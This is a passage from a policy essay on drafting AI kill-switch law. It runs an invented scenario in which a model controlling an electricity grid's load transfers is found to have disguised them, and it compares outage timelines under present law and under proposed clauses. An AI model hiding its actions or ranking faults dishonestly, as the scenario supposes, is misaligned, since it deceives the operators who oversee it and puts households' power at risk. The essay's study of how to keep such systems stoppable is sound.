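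Lawmakers who take this worry too far would create the opposite danger by exempting any model that a critical system depends on. The exemption would cover the models that are most important to be able to stop, since a model that controls a power grid can do far more damage than one that helps with homework. A developer could also make its model exempt by selling it to one hospital. Lawmakers may still be tempted, because power grids and financial systems are highly interconnected, as The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) notes.

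The draft therefore contains no exemption. An essential operator could ask for a short delay, perhaps 30 minutes, to reach a safe state. It could also keep using any function that did not share the fault. If a hospital still could not manage without the model after 30 minutes, there would have been a problem with the fallback test it had supposedly passed.

### The electricity company under present law

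Present law allows the invented case to unfold like this.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Thursday, 8 pm | The developer finds the disguised transfers. No law clearly requires it to tell the electricity company |
| Thursday, 11 pm | Its lawyers still disagree about whether the suspension clause covers a fault in the model, so the model stays on |
| Friday, 10 am | The developer phones the company |
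| Friday, 11 am | The company disconnects the model, and six engineers start tracing unfinished transfers by hand |
| Friday, 8 pm | The engineers finish, and the network is in a safe state |
| Saturday, 8 am | The gale begins, and the engineers work in shifts of three |
| Monday, 8 am | Crews make the last repair |

Households lose 684,000 customer-hours of electricity. It isn't obvious that anyone has broken the law. A regulator might criticise the company for its limited backup arrangements, but only after the storm.

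The developer could also have withdrawn the model at 8:15 pm on Thursday without calling anyone. The engineers could then have traced the transfers overnight and slept on Friday, which would have been better for Saturday. But the model might have stopped halfway through a sequence of transfers, while the company knew only that its software was returning errors. The law doesn't encourage either course, or the 8:10 pm phone call that would have been better than both.

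### The same weekend under the drafted clauses

The main differences arise before Thursday. The company has 12 trained engineers because it could not have put the model into service without them. It has also set up every load transfer to finish or reverse itself if the model loses its connection, and the control desk can see which has happened.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Thursday, 8 pm | The developer's duty officer sees the evidence and has the authority to act |
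| Thursday, 8:10 pm | The officer phones the control desk. They agree to end the model's load transfers and let it go on ranking faults |
| Thursday, 8:25 pm | The control desk confirms that the network is in a safe state |
| Thursday, 9 pm | The developer tells the regulator what it stopped, what it saw and what it doesn't understand |
| Thursday, midnight | The developer has searched other customers' logs and phoned those at risk |
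| Friday, 9 am | Engineers run records of past storms through the model and compare its rankings with the old program's |
| Friday, 3 pm | The two companies decide whether the model may rank faults during the gale |
| Saturday, 8 am | The gale begins, with six engineers on each shift |
| Saturday, 11 pm | Crews make the last repair, if the model is still ranking faults |
| Sunday, 8 pm | The developer files its written reasons for keeping load transfers off |

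If the model keeps ranking faults, households lose 90,000 customer-hours. If the companies withdraw it completely, households lose 252,000, and crews finish at 8 am on Sunday. Both are far below the 684,000 lost under the first timetable.

Friday's decision is still difficult, because a model that disguised its load transfers might also rank faults dishonestly. Suppose dishonest rankings would send crews away from a failing substation and leave 60,000 homes without power for a day, which is 1.44 million customer-hours. Withdrawing the model would add 162,000 customer-hours of outages, so it is the better choice if the probability of dishonest rankings is above about 11%. The engineers can't measure that probability exactly, but a few rankings that nobody can explain would probably persuade them that it is above the threshold.

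With the original six engineers working three at a time, withdrawal would cost an extra 594,000 customer-hours, and the threshold would be about 41%. The company would have good reason to keep using a model that it strongly suspected of lying. Adding six engineers makes it reasonable to withdraw the model on a modest suspicion.

Either company could insist on withdrawing the model, even if the other objected. The safe harbour would protect both from claims over the slower repairs, and the fund would pay for the second shift's overtime. The regulator could still fine the developer if careless training had caused the fault.

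On Monday the developer may still not know why the model disguised the transfers. But it could let the model move load again once the company had capped the total load the model could move in an hour, a control the company could have installed eighteen months earlier.
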